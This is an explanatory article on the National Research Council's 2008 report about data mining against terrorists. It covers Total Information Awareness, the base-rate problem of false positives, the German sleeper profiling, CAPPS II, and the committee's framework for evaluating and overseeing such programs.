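# The National Research Council's 2008 Report on Data Mining Against Terrorists

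## What the report is and why it was written

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* is a book-length study of how the US government should decide whether to search personal data for signs of terrorism. A committee of 21 experts wrote it, and the Council released it on 7 October 2008. In its best-known finding, the committee concluded that identifying terrorists automatically, by data mining or any other known method, is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. Data mining is the use of algorithms to find patterns in large databases or to rank the records in them.

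The report made two recommendations. The first was that agencies should have to evaluate every information-based program for detecting and countering terrorists, before deploying it and periodically afterwards, to check whether it works, is lawful and fits the country's values. (An information-based program is one that relies on information about individuals, including its staff and procedures as well as its software.) The second was that the government should review its privacy laws from time to time. The committee wanted Congress in particular to consider limits on how agencies use personal information, since existing law dealt mainly with how they gather it.

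The committee took the terrorist threat seriously, gave high priority to programs that might detect attacks in advance, and thought that commercial and government databases could hold important clues. But it doubted how much a machine could do with them. The committee's co-chair William Perry said, "More data does not mean better data." *More data does not mean better* (2008), a post on the blog The Googlization of Everything, reproduced his remark along with the press release.

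### The committee and its charge

The National Research Council is part of the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of scholars whose 1863 congressional charter obliges it to advise the federal government on scientific matters. The Academy set up the Council in 1916, and the Council does most of this advisory work. Nineteen outside reviewers read the draft report but were not asked to endorse it. The committee and the institution are responsible for its conclusions.

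According to *Report Casts Doubt on Anti-terrorism Tools* (Schaffhauser, 2008), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation requested the study in 2005. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, the National Center for Education Statistics and the National Academies themselves also contributed money. Homeland Security had a direct interest in the findings because it was running programs such as Project Hostile Intent, which aimed to screen travelers for deception with automatic sensors.

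Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Charles Vest, president of the National Academy of Engineering, co-chaired the committee. Gil Kerlikowske came from the Seattle Police Department and Earl Boebert from Sandia National Laboratories. Orin Kerr and Fred Cate were law professors, and Schaffhauser reported that Cate did most of the writing on the evaluation framework. Louise Richardson studied terrorism. Many members came from statistics and computer science, and the committee was skeptical of data mining even though some of its members had built careers on it. Stephen Fienberg, William DuMouchel and Daryl Pregibon were statisticians, Tom Mitchell had written a well-known textbook on machine learning, and Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft Research worked on cryptography and the mathematics of privacy.

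The sponsors wanted a conceptual framework that policy makers and the public could use to judge such technologies. The charge covered both data mining and behavioral surveillance, meaning attempts to read deception or hostile intent from a person's face, voice or body. The committee met six times between 2005 and 2007 and heard from many speakers, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the National Counterterrorism Center, a retired National Security Agency official and a former head of Israel's Ben Gurion Airport. The members sometimes disagreed, and the co-chairs and a staff scientist had to mediate.

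The committee did not evaluate any specific government program, and it used only unclassified material. It defended relying on unclassified material by arguing that the principles of data mining are not secret and apply equally to secret programs. That seems right for the general argument, but some classified program may have had results that would have changed the committee's mind.

The National Research Council report gives a history and an assessment of one program, Total Information Awareness (TIA), in an appendix. Perry and Vest wrote in the preface that TIA had "loomed large in the background" when the committee was appointed.

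### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious long-term research, set up an Information Awareness Office. Its head was John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, as Markoff reported in *Chief Takes Over at Agency To Thwart Attacks on U.S.* (2002). The TIA project was to combine the office's other work into one prototype system.

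In *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, a speech to a DARPA conference in August 2002, Poindexter compared finding terrorists to finding submarines in an ocean of noise. He reasoned that people who plan an attack have to travel, rent, buy and move money. Each transaction leaves a record, and together the records might form a "signature" that software could pick out from everybody else's. In Government Executive's *Defense agency makes progress on homeland technologies* (2002), Robert Popp of the same office gave examples: credit card purchases, applications for pilot's licenses, and scientific degrees that might indicate expertise with weapons of mass destruction.

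A detective usually starts with a person and asks what that person has been doing. Total Information Awareness (TIA), as the National Research Council report described it, would instead start with transactions and events in bulk, look for suspicious patterns among them, and use those patterns to identify people. Police or intelligence officers would then investigate those people in the normal way.

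The motivating case was September 11. The hijackers had taken flight training, showing interest in level flight but not in takeoff and landing. They had bought one-way tickets late and with cash. Their bank accounts had received foreign deposits, and telephone records linked them to one another. Together these acts look like a plot, even if no single one was unlawful. TIA's designers hoped that a computer could make the connection beforehand. The committee later had to face the technical question of whether software can find in advance a pattern that is plain in hindsight.

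Private companies already held most of the data relevant to Total Information Awareness (TIA). The program therefore raised many questions about government access to existing data, but few about collecting new information. The databases might cover the everyday lives of most Americans.

Poindexter knew that this would be sensitive. He promised research on privacy protection and said that his office would develop its algorithms on artificial data. A simulation would generate billions of innocent transactions, and a "red team" playing terrorists would hide its own among them. He also said that discussions had begun with the National Academy of Sciences about a long-range study of information policy, three years before the Council convened Perry and Vest's committee. But the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, from March 2003, described a test site at Fort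 Belvoir where DARPA also tried out tools on real data about Americans that intelligence agencies could already legally use.

Pentagon officials put the program's cost at $10 million for fiscal 2003, counting only the work of integrating its parts. All 16 research efforts, including the integration, came to $137.5 million that year. According to the Congressional Research Service, $53 million of this went to data mining and analysis, and much of the rest went to machine translation and to war games and other tools for decision makers.

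It is less clear what threat TIA was supposed to meet. Some accounts the committee found described terrorism in general. According to others, TIA was based on the assumption that the government would protect a small number of high-value targets. Hardening those targets would force terrorists to attack in particular ways, which would limit the threats TIA had to look for. The committee thought its history of the program was accurate but possibly incomplete, because parts of TIA were classified.

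### The vote to end it

The public controversy began in November 2002, when William Safire's New York Times column, *You Are a Suspect* (2002), warned of a "computerized dossier on your private life" that would combine commercial records with everything the government held. DARPA expected to need three to five years to build a prototype, though Safire wrote as if the system were weeks away. He was more accurate about its scope, since one of Poindexter's projects, Genisys, aimed to treat the world's scattered databases as if they were one.

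Critics of Total Information Awareness (TIA) objected mainly on privacy grounds, though some also doubted that the system could work without giving investigators too many false leads. In January 2003 the Senate backed an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden, which became law the next month as part of a large spending bill. It gave the administration 90 days to send Congress a detailed report on TIA or lose the funding, unless the president certified that a report was impracticable and that stopping the research would endanger national security. It also barred deployment of any TIA component without specific approval from Congress, except for military operations overseas and foreign intelligence work against people who were not US persons.

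DARPA submitted its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) on the deadline, 20 May, and gave the program a new name. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *TIA report addresses privacy concerns* (2003), DARPA explained that the old name had created the impression of a system for "developing dossiers on U.S. citizens".

Renaming the program did not save it. The House was willing to let the research continue, and its July 2003 text, which appears in beSpacific's *Limitations on Total Information Awareness Program Deployment*, restricted only deployment and transfer to other agencies. The Senate wanted to eliminate the funding. In September, negotiators for the two chambers sided with the Senate and ordered Poindexter's office closed immediately, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations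 Act, 2004* (2003). They let DARPA keep a handful of the office's projects, on early warning of biological attack, war gaming, and speech and translation, saying these were not really parts of TIA.

The result was Section 8131 of the *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, which became law on 30 September 2003. The section barred money from that act "or any other Act" from going to TIA under either name, to its components, or to a successor program in any federal department.

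The ban did not apply to "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which Congress funded through the intelligence budget and described only in a classified annex. Agencies could deploy these tools only for lawful military operations abroad, or for lawful foreign intelligence activities conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. On its face, that last condition permitted use inside the United States as long as every target was a noncitizen. The limits covered deployment and implementation, but not research.

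Congress ended TIA as a public DARPA program, but much of the research continued elsewhere in the government. This helps explain why the Council convened a committee two years later. The co-chairs thought that the issues TIA raised were still unresolved and that other government data mining projects kept raising them.

### Terms the committee used

The National Research Council committee divided data mining into two broad types, though it granted that real systems often mix them. Subject-based data mining starts from a known suspect, event or lead and follows its connections. For example, police might note the license plate of a car at the scene of an attack, look up the owner, and then check the owner's recent phone calls, money transfers and travel. A detective with enough time could do this by hand, but a computer can do it faster and more widely. In the report's first chapter, the committee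 expressed little doubt that this is useful.

Pattern-based data mining starts without a suspect, and software searches a mass of records for any that fit a pattern or look unusual. For example, a group of apparently unrelated people from the same foreign country might book seats on one flight at the same time, without return tickets. A statistician can estimate how often this would happen if there were no terrorism at all. Analysts can ignore the bookings if it would happen constantly, but may want to look further if it would almost never happen and they find it suspicious. Behavior can be unusual compared with other people's, as here, or with the same person's past, which is how a bank notices odd spending on a credit card.

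An algorithm can learn to make such distinctions from a training set, a collection of examples already labeled as of interest or not. The committee's model case was airport baggage screening, worked through in the technical appendix of the National Research Council report. Travelers frequently pack forbidden items, often by accident, so screening provides many examples of bags with and without them, and inspectors can plant more. Someone can also open a bag to establish the ground truth, meaning what is actually inside, and check the method's output against it. Terrorist plots provide far fewer examples to learn from, which is a major reason for the committee's main conclusion.

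Any method of this sort makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an innocent person or event that the method flags, as when a bank blocks the card of a customer who has gone on vacation. A false negative is a real case that the method misses, such as a thief whose purchases with a stolen card look ordinary.

Most data mining techniques only rank records from least to most interesting, and a person has to decide where to set the cutoff. A stricter cutoff flags fewer innocent people but usually misses more guilty ones. The committee thought the cutoff should depend on what happens to the people above it, because keeping someone off an airplane calls for more certainty than having an analyst read a few more records.

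The committee called the most ambitious use of these methods "automated terrorist identification". This meant automatically searching large databases for any anomalous pattern that might indicate a plot. The committee judged such searches neither feasible nor desirable.

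## Why the committee found automated identification infeasible

In Conclusion 6 of its report, the committee reasoned that data mining had worked well enough in business, for example in catching fraud, to be worth exploring against terrorism. But it called detecting and preempting an attack "vastly more difficult" than the commercial problems.

The first sentence of Conclusion 7 limits pattern-based data mining mainly, "if not exclusively", to helping people decide where to spend scarce investigative resources. It also rules out arresting people, searching them or denying them rights solely because of a data mining result. The famous second sentence rejects automated terrorist identification "through data mining (or any other known methodology)" as neither feasible nor desirable.

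The committee argued that a search for anomalies, with no definite idea of what a threatening pattern looks like, will turn up far more innocent activity than plots. There would be too many false leads for any reasonable number of investigators to follow up. Appendix H contains the longer argument.

### The argument step by step

An algorithm that learns from labeled examples needs many examples of both terrorists and non-terrorists, and there are very few known terrorists. The committee knew of no data set that covered a varied group of people from both categories and labeled each of them correctly. Even a good data set would describe past attacks, so an algorithm trained on it could miss a new kind of plot. The committee drew on *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), in which Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute,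 a libertarian think tank, had already made this argument. They pointed out that banks model credit card fraud from many thousands of known cases a year, while major terrorist incidents come once or twice every few years and differ in planning and execution.

Without examples, software can only look for whatever is unusual. But ordinary people often do unusual things, such as visiting new places, withdrawing more money than before and calling people they have never called. The committee also pointed out that the more characteristics a search considers together, the more likely it is that any given person's combination will look odd. Suppose that each characteristic is unusual in 1 percent of people, independently of the others. Checking 20 characteristics would then make 18 percent of the population stand out on at least one, and checking 100 would make 63 percent stand out. Real characteristics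 are not independent, so these numbers are only an illustration. Total Information Awareness (TIA) was based on the hope that more transactions would make a plot easier to see. More transactions can help someone who knows which combination to look for, but they make a search for anything odd less effective.

The data would also contain many errors, especially after record linkage, the matching of records in different databases that belong to the same person. People marry, move and use nicknames, clerks misspell names, and some Social Security numbers are wrong or shared. According to the first chapter of the National Research Council report, even the Census Bureau's well-designed automated matching reliably links only about 75 percent of people, though some of the rest have no match to find. Linkage errors matter a great deal when a search depends on combinations of activities. A suspicious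 set of purchases and trips may belong to two innocent people with the same name, while a plotter's activities may be split between two apparent people who both look harmless.

Terrorists can also change their behavior to avoid detection. They already use aliases and false documents and move often. Schneier's *Data Mining for Terrorists Doesn't Work* (2008) quotes a commentator who argued that credit scores would be worthless if borrowers could hide their past defaults the way terrorists can hide their tracks. The committee was less pessimistic. It expected some patterns to be hard to hide, and thought a varied set of algorithms might catch people who evaded one of them. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that perfect concealment would defeat every kind of police work, which seems right. Evasion is therefore a weaker argument against data mining in particular than the lack of examples.

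The last difficulty is in finding out whether a system works. An agency can estimate its false positives by investigating a sample of the people it flags. False negatives are much harder, because no one can be sure that the system missed a terrorist until that person acts. The committee considered some ways around this:

- Analysts could label tens of thousands of real people, but the sample would probably contain very few terrorists.
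- They could loosen the definition of a person of interest to get more examples, but the algorithm would then learn to flag more innocent people.
- They could add fictitious terrorists. The algorithm would then at best imitate the analysts who invented them, and would not anticipate plots that those analysts would overlook.

How much these problems matter depends partly on the size of the attack. A small attack needs so little preparation that the committee thought the problem of picking out its traces was "probably insoluble" in practice. A group capable of a nuclear attack would have to prepare far more, but would probably also be careful to avoid leaving records. The committee thought data mining might be most useful against attacks of intermediate size, such as car or truck bombs that could kill tens or hundreds of people.

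### Why credit scoring works

The committee compared identifying terrorists with credit scoring, one of data mining's clearest successes. Lenders have years of records on people who repaid their loans and people who did not, and defaults are common enough to learn from. Some lenders also make loans to a sample of applicants they would normally reject, to find out whether the rejections were justified. Applicants try to manipulate their scores, but lenders have been able to adjust their models. When an applicant has no credit history, lenders can use data on similar people. If they approve a few bad loans, they lose some money.

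An agency drawing up a no-fly list has almost none of these advantages. It has incomplete data with little predictive power, too few attackers to learn from, and no easy way to correct for false passports. Data on similar people help much less, and missing one attacker could be disastrous. The committee was not surprised that passenger screening programs such as CAPPS II had drawn severe criticism for their false positives. Human screeners eventually let most flagged passengers board, though some passengers missed their flights.

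### The arithmetic of rare events

The National Research Council committee wrote that any realistic cutoff, applied to individuals, would probably produce "enormous numbers of false positives", but its report contains no worked calculation of how many innocent people a system would flag.

Suppose that 1,000 terrorists live among 300 million people, and that a system flags 99 percent of the terrorists and 1 percent of everyone else. These rates are invented, and probably very generous. The system would flag 990 terrorists. It would also flag about 3 million innocent people. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged person is really a terrorist:

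P(terrorist | flagged) = (0.99 × 1,000) / (0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 299,999,000) = 990 / 3,000,980 ≈ 0.00033

That is about one in 3,000. If it took one working day to clear each person, clearing them all would take around 12,000 person-years.

The problem is the low base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the group being sought, which here is one in 300,000. Perfect detection would add only ten more terrorists to the list, so the false positive rate is what has to improve. It would have to fall enormously, to about one innocent person in 300,000, for half of the people flagged to be terrorists.

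Critics of TIA often made calculations of this sort. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, quoted several of them, including a Scientific American editorial that also assumed 1,000 terrorists and arrived at 2.8 million innocent suspects. They also found an exaggeration in the Association for Computing Machinery's warning that monthly screening with a 0.1 percent error rate could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year. That total assumed the system would wrongly flag different people every month, but it would probably flag many of the same people again, so the total could be up to ten times too high.

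The committee called it fallacious to argue that millions of false positives are acceptable if they prevent another September 11, on the principle of "better safe than sorry", because catching one more terrorist would almost certainly mean flagging a huge number of innocent people. Clearing those people would also harm security by keeping investigators from better leads.

### The German search for sleepers

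Germany tried something similar after September 11. According to the National Research Council report, the police drew up a profile based largely on the hijackers: Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students, lived legally in Germany and came from one of 26 listed countries. They ran the profile against the registers of residents, universities and foreigners, and got about 32,000 matches.

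The police then compared the matches with a database of about 4 million people who had relevant knowledge or access to possible targets, such as pilots and employees of airports and nuclear plants. This left 1,689 potential "sleepers", terrorists who live quietly until it is time to act. After a year of investigation, the police had not identified any sleepers. They arrested seven suspected members of a terrorist cell in Hamburg, but none fit the profile. The exercise used data on about 8.3 million people and ended after about 18 months.

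This evidence is only suggestive. Perhaps there were no sleepers among the 1,689 because there were hardly any in Germany. The police also used a fixed profile of personal characteristics, not one learned by an algorithm. But the Hamburg arrests do suggest that the last attackers' characteristics were a poor guide to finding the next ones.

One of the people profiled, a Moroccan student, complained to Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht. Its *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) allowed police to use such profiling preventively only when there was a specific danger to something as important as life or the security of the state. The general threat of terrorism since September 11 was not enough. The student's state, North Rhine-Westphalia, had alone profiled some 5 million people, according to DW's *German Court Restricts Police Profiling to Find Terrorists*.

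Jonas and Harper described an American case that at first looks more successful. Soon after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, searched its records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His list had 1,200 names, including five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper stressed that more than 99 percent of the list was wrong, even though Asher already knew who the attackers were. Still, one in 240 is far better than picking names at random. Such a list could be worth an investigator's time if someone could produce it before an attack, but Asher did not show that this was possible.

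### What the committee still thought useful

The base-rate arithmetic also explains why the committee favored searches that begin with a known suspect. Another reader of Schneier's blog considered a terrorist with 1,000 contacts, one of whom is also a terrorist. A test with the same error rates as above would probably flag that contact and about ten innocent people. Police would have a good start, since about one in eleven of the people flagged would be a terrorist.

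Jonas and Harper argued that this approach might have disrupted the September 11 plot. Two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were already suspects. They lived together in San Diego and held driver's licenses in their own names, and al-Hazmi was in the phone book. Other hijackers shared addresses, a phone number, credit cards and a frequent flyer number. The FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

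The committee also saw value in searching for patterns that analysts already had reason to suspect, either because earlier plots had followed them or because a particular target left attackers few options. For example, each member of a group might buy a harmless amount of some chemical while the group's total was dangerous. Such searches will tend to miss new methods, but the committee saw a real benefit in pushing terrorists toward methods they have never tried, because that makes their planning harder.

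Other tools would save analysts time by detecting aliases, gathering one person's scattered records or indexing surveillance video. Most of these need no training set. An algorithm that was bad at recognizing terrorists could still help if it was very good at recognizing innocent behavior, because it could shorten the list that people had to check. The committee wanted people to make the decisions, but it worried that a young, inexperienced analyst would play it safe and accept whatever the computer produced.

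Later evidence suggests that the committee was too confident when it called searches that start from a suspect "certain to be very useful". The National Security Agency (NSA) searched Americans' telephone records this way after collecting them in bulk under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. According to Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*, one of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that a number was associated with terrorism.

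In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on the NSA's metadata program. The board's chairman described it to Congress as an independent agency in the executive branch (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). Even with classified briefings, the board could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In its summary, the board credited the program with "only limited value" and recommended ending it (reproduced in beSpacific, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata*). Free Government Information lists dissenting statements by two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook. But Leahy (2014), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, noted that a presidential review group had also found the program was not essential.

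Investigators can follow a suspect's calls by asking the phone company for that suspect's records, without holding everyone else's. The board's finding is therefore mainly evidence against bulk collection. It also shows that searching an enormous database can add very little, even when the search starts from a reasonable suspicion.

### How firm the conclusion was

Conclusion 7 is more categorical than the discussion behind it. In Appendix H of the National Research Council report, the committee expected "minimal" benefits from pattern-based methods that had neither a training set nor a starting suspect. But it also wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether such methods could discover subtle new signs of a plot that analysts would have missed, and it supported a full research program on a system combining many data mining tools with human analysts. In the first chapter, it wrote that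 no argument ruled out pattern-based data mining in advance, and that a modest investment might be well worth making because the potential gains were large.

The committee's position is mostly consistent. It rejected a machine that looks for any anomaly and identifies terrorists by itself, and supported research on tools that rank cases for people to examine. But a tool that discovers signs no analyst had thought of would be fairly close to what the committee calls infeasible in Conclusion 7.

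The committee's claim that automated identification is not "desirable" is also stronger than the explanation that follows it, which says only that the desirability of developing it is "highly questionable" because it would produce so many false leads. So in that passage, automated identification is undesirable largely because it would not work. If someone found a way to cut the false leads drastically, the committee would have to base its objection on its separate concerns about privacy and civil liberties.

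### Objections

Daniel Tunkelang, who built search tools at the software company Endeca, objected in The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report* that low-tech methods have false positives too, and argued that data mining should be judged by whether it works better than the alternatives. He had not yet read the report. The committee largely agreed with him, since it wanted agencies to use data mining where people and software together make better decisions than people alone. But a tip from a neighbor already points to a particular person, and the committee noted that tips take much less sifting than the everyday activities of a whole population.

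A commenter asked Tunkelang how anyone could train a system on a few dozen attacks. He answered that anomaly detection does not need labeled examples. The commenter replied that a farmer who buys fertilizer and a friend who rents a van do nothing anomalous until the day they build a bomb. Tunkelang's response was close to the committee's own position. He conceded that software probably could not spot a plot at that level, but he still expected machine learning to help analysts who had gathered more data from likely places than they could read.

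In Senate testimony responding to critics of prediction such as Jonas and Harper, Taipale (2007) argued that counterterrorism needs predictive tools and that good design can reconcile them with privacy.

The best technical reply came from Jensen and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts with some DARPA funding. They argued that the usual calculations assume a naive system that judges each person separately and only once. Their simulation put people in groups of five and made 2 percent of the groups terrorist cells. A first pass gave everyone a suspicion score, and terrorists scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on average. A second pass averaged each person's score with those of their contacts. An innocent person with an unusually high score usually has contacts with low scores, so averaging removes many false alarms. The second pass performed better than the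 first at every cutoff.

They also tried collecting contact records only around the people with the top 2 percent of scores. This version was less accurate, but it needed complete records on only about 10 percent of the population.

In the best case, a person's contacts are exactly the other four members of their group, and averaging widens the gap from 1.5 to about 3.4 standard deviations. If the cutoff is set to catch half of 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people, then by a rough calculation false alarms would fall from about 20 million to about 120,000. That still leaves around 240 innocent people flagged for every terrorist caught, though further passes with new data might reduce the number again. The base-rate argument is therefore very strong against a single sweep of the population, but it does not rule out every system with several stages.

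Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that their model does nothing to catch lone attackers and that terrorists could evade it by not contacting one another. They also noted that it assumes errors do not cluster within groups, although a trait that raises one innocent person's score may well be common among their relatives and friends. The committee cited this work when discussing the analysis of groups instead of individuals. It thought this approach could significantly reduce false positives, but that methods for narrowing down the possible groups were still unproven.

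Machine learning has improved enormously since 2008, which affects some parts of the committee's argument more than others. The committee observed that most data gathered specifically on terrorists was free text, video and audio. Current models can read and transcribe such material, and they can probably match messy records better too, so analysts may have much more to gain than they did then. But the committee also thought that results usually depend more on the data than on the choice of algorithm. Terrorist plots are still rare, so even a better model has few real examples to learn from. In the illustrative population above, it could wrongly flag only one in 300,000 innocent people if half its flags were to be right, and its operators would still struggle to learn how many terrorists it had missed.

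## The questions every program should have to answer

The committee's framework is a list of questions for officials to answer about any program that uses personal data against terrorism, from identity checks at government buildings to the mining of commercial records. Chapter 2 of the National Research Council report divides them into questions about whether the program works and questions about whether it is lawful and fits the country's values. Many of the questions came from earlier advisory groups or from standards that companies already follow when they buy computer systems, and the committee claimed originality only for combining them.

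### How an agency would use the framework

The committee wanted agencies to answer the questions before buying or deploying a program. They would answer them again when the program entered a new phase (identifying a need, research, building the system, or operation), when they changed it or put it to a new use, and at regular intervals after that. This applied to classified programs and programs already in operation as well. The committee knew of no data mining or deception detection program in operation that had gone through such an evaluation. Independent experts were to take part, and agencies were to publish as much of the result as secrecy allowed.

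The committee did not set a minimum level of effectiveness for every program, because it thought the acceptable level depends on how serious the threat is and how much the program burdens people. Grounding every airplane would prevent all bombings in flight, but nobody would accept it. An agency may skip a question that does not apply if it explains why, but it may not skip one because it is hard. Officials then use the answers to decide whether the program is effective enough and protects privacy well enough to go ahead. A bad answer may lead them to change or cancel the program.

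The committee wanted a senior official, preferably one confirmed by the Senate, to certify in writing that any program using identifiable personal data complies with the framework before the program goes ahead. This is the framework's strongest safeguard, but it still leaves a lot to the agency. An official who badly wants a program can decide that a weak answer is good enough, so the framework depends heavily on outsiders checking the answers.

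### Does the program work?

The National Research Council report lists twelve criteria for effectiveness. An agency must first state precisely what its program is for, and whether a cheaper or less intrusive method would work. Auditors later judge the program against this purpose, so the agency must announce any change to the purpose.

A program should next have to show scientific and experimental grounds for expecting it to work. Testing should go from theory to simulation, then to the laboratory, small field trials and larger ones. The committee thought that skipping stages had wasted hundreds of millions of dollars on systems that did not work. Testers should replicate successful results, try the system on historical data, and have a red team attack it without warning the operators. A search for any anomalous pattern would probably fail this requirement, because there are so few known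 plots to test it on.

Several criteria concern the move from the laboratory to the field. A method that works on a small database may fail on a realistic amount of data. The agency also has to specify who will use the program and how, check that it works with other systems, and make sure that user errors or simple countermeasures will not defeat it. The committee blamed politicians for some of the poor testing, saying that Congress had been too quick to judge systems that agencies were only testing and that administration officials had not been frank about needing test data.

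The data should be accurate, current and hard to manipulate, and the agency should protect them from misuse. No agency or vendor should do all the testing of a program it promotes. If the program is secret, another agency or scientists with security clearances can test it. The agency should keep assessing the program once it is running and document the results, including failures and their causes. It should also have outsiders who understand the science examine the documents.

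### Is it lawful and acceptable?

The two halves of the framework overlap because an intrusion on privacy that achieves nothing is unjustified, though an effective program can still be unacceptable.

The agency should use personal information only where it is reasonably necessary and no equally effective method uses less of it. A program should not rely exclusively on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and worship. Records that belong to companies or other agencies should stay where they are if possible, because copies are difficult to correct and update.

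A program's rate of false positives has to be acceptable given the purpose of the search, what happens to the people flagged, and how likely they are to face further investigation. The committee did not set a maximum rate. Someone in the agency must be responsible for tracking and correcting these errors. The system should keep a permanent, tamper-resistant record of who looked at which data and when.

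The administrative criteria include staff training, a privacy officer senior enough to influence policy, an independent audit at least once a year, and an annual report to Congress. The most demanding is outside authorization, usually from a court. It applies if a program uses sensitive personal data, or data that was collected secretly, obtained from a third party without the person's consent, or collected for an incompatible purpose.

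Almost any program that mined commercial records would meet at least one of these conditions, so the committee was asking for much more than the law required. According to the National Research Council report, Supreme Court decisions in 1976 and 1979 established that people have no constitutional expectation of privacy in records that a third party holds. Almost any agency could therefore get such records with a subpoena that no judge had reviewed.

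### An example: CAPPS II

The committee's account of the second Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS II) contains enough detail to try some of the questions on it.

The purpose of CAPPS II was unstable. Congress had told the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to match airline passengers against a terrorist watch list. CAPPS II was also meant to verify passengers' identities and estimate the risk each one posed. In May 2003 James Loy, who ran the TSA, assured Congress that it was a tool for aviation security and not for law enforcement. Less than three months later, an official notice extended it to people with outstanding warrants for violent crimes. The National Research Council committee used this as its example of mission creep, the spread of a program beyond the purpose it was approved for.

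The same notice improved privacy in another respect. The TSA had originally planned to keep passenger data for up to 50 years, but now said it would keep them for "a certain number of days", according to Nextgov's *TSA tinkers with privacy plan* (2003). The notice, in the Federal Register (2003), took effect only for internal testing, so the program's purpose had grown before it began operating.

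CAPPS II would have taken each passenger's name, address, telephone number and date of birth and checked them against commercial and government databases. It would then have determined whether the passenger needed extra screening or should not fly at all. The National Research Council report gives no false positive rate for the system, but it cites a February 2004 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO found that the TSA was sufficiently addressing only one of eight key issues. The other seven included data accuracy, preventing abuse, and redress for passengers. GAO's *Aviation Security*, testimony from the following month, listed the possible expansion of the program's mission among the major risks to its success.

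Even a low error rate would have mattered at the scale of airport screening. About 1.3 billion people passed through the checkpoints of 176 American airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013). A system that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would have stopped about 1,800 innocent people a day. That might be acceptable if each faced a second bag search, but not if they all missed their flights.

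The TSA abandoned CAPPS II in 2004 and replaced it with Secure Flight. By 2007 the Department of Homeland Security had cut Secure Flight back to comparing a passenger's name, and optionally date of birth and sex, with the watch list. The program would use no commercial data or risk scores. By April 2010, according to GAO's *Data Mining* (2011), the TSA had generally met all the conditions for developing Secure Flight. Its narrow purpose and limited use of data probably made those conditions easier to meet.

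The committee wanted agencies to evaluate any new purpose for a program with the same care as the original one, and not to expand a program hastily in a crisis. It did not oppose every expansion. Its examples of undesirable expansion were using counterterrorism data to find tax evaders and parents who owe child support. Those are easier cases than a wanted murderer trying to board a plane. Someone might argue that the airport should stop him even if its system was built to find terrorists.

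### Testing on artificial populations

The committee recommended that researchers develop these programs with synthetic population data, artificial records that imitate a real population without describing real people. In the committee's view, the very uncertain benefits of an unproven technology do not justify a definite loss of privacy. Researchers would hide records of terrorist activity among the artificial ones, as Poindexter had planned for Total Information Awareness. They could base the hidden records on past plots, such as the September 11 hijackers' movements and purchases, or on the judgment of experienced analysts. If a fully artificial database proved too hard to build, they could use real records with the identities masked.

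As the National Research Council report acknowledges, synthetic data cannot show that a method works in the real world. Invented terrorists reflect only their inventors' assumptions, and records of the hijackers can show only that a system would have caught a plot that has already happened. The committee considered this a minimum test, not a sufficient one. The invented innocent people may well also lack some of the odd habits that cause false positives in real life.

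The committee proposed deploying programs in small steps. An agency would try a promising system at a few sites, compare it with the existing one, fix the problems, and only then expand it. The committee conceded that systems would reach these first sites without real-world validation. This conflicts somewhat with its demand that agencies demonstrate effectiveness before deployment, because the first sites are really part of the experiment. The compromise still seems reasonable for false positives, which a small trial can count. It helps much less with false negatives, because a trial at a few sites will probably not encounter any terrorists.

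The committee left policy makers the option of using real data in research, but said they should openly acknowledge the resulting loss of privacy.

### Oversight, redress and limits on use

Recommendation 1c of the National Research Council report calls for independent overseers to "mine the miners and track the trackers". The system would log every query and command under the name of the person who made it, and overseers would search the logs with the same data mining tools that analysts use. The committee mentioned hospital clerks who read celebrities' records out of curiosity, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. Such checks might have exposed Hanssen's misuse of the bureau's computers sooner. Rare events are less of a problem here than in a search for terrorists, because an agency has far fewer users than the country has residents and can ask an employee to explain a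 suspicious query.

The committee also wanted redress for innocent people harmed by a program. They should at least get an acknowledgment and a correction of the faulty data, and in some cases perhaps money. The committee said a program should be robust enough to work even if terrorists use the complaints process to learn how to avoid detection.

In its second main recommendation, the committee asked Congress to consider limits on how agencies use data, because limits on collection do little good when agencies can easily obtain data that companies have already collected. For example, a law could let an agency search passenger data for terrorists but forbid it to use the results in ordinary criminal cases.

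The committee admitted that people who distrust the government would find such a rule less comforting than a limit on collection, because officials who already have the data can break the rule more easily. It hoped audits would reassure them over time. It also thought companies should not be liable merely for obeying an apparently lawful demand for data, as long as individuals could still challenge the law behind the demand.

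### What became of the framework

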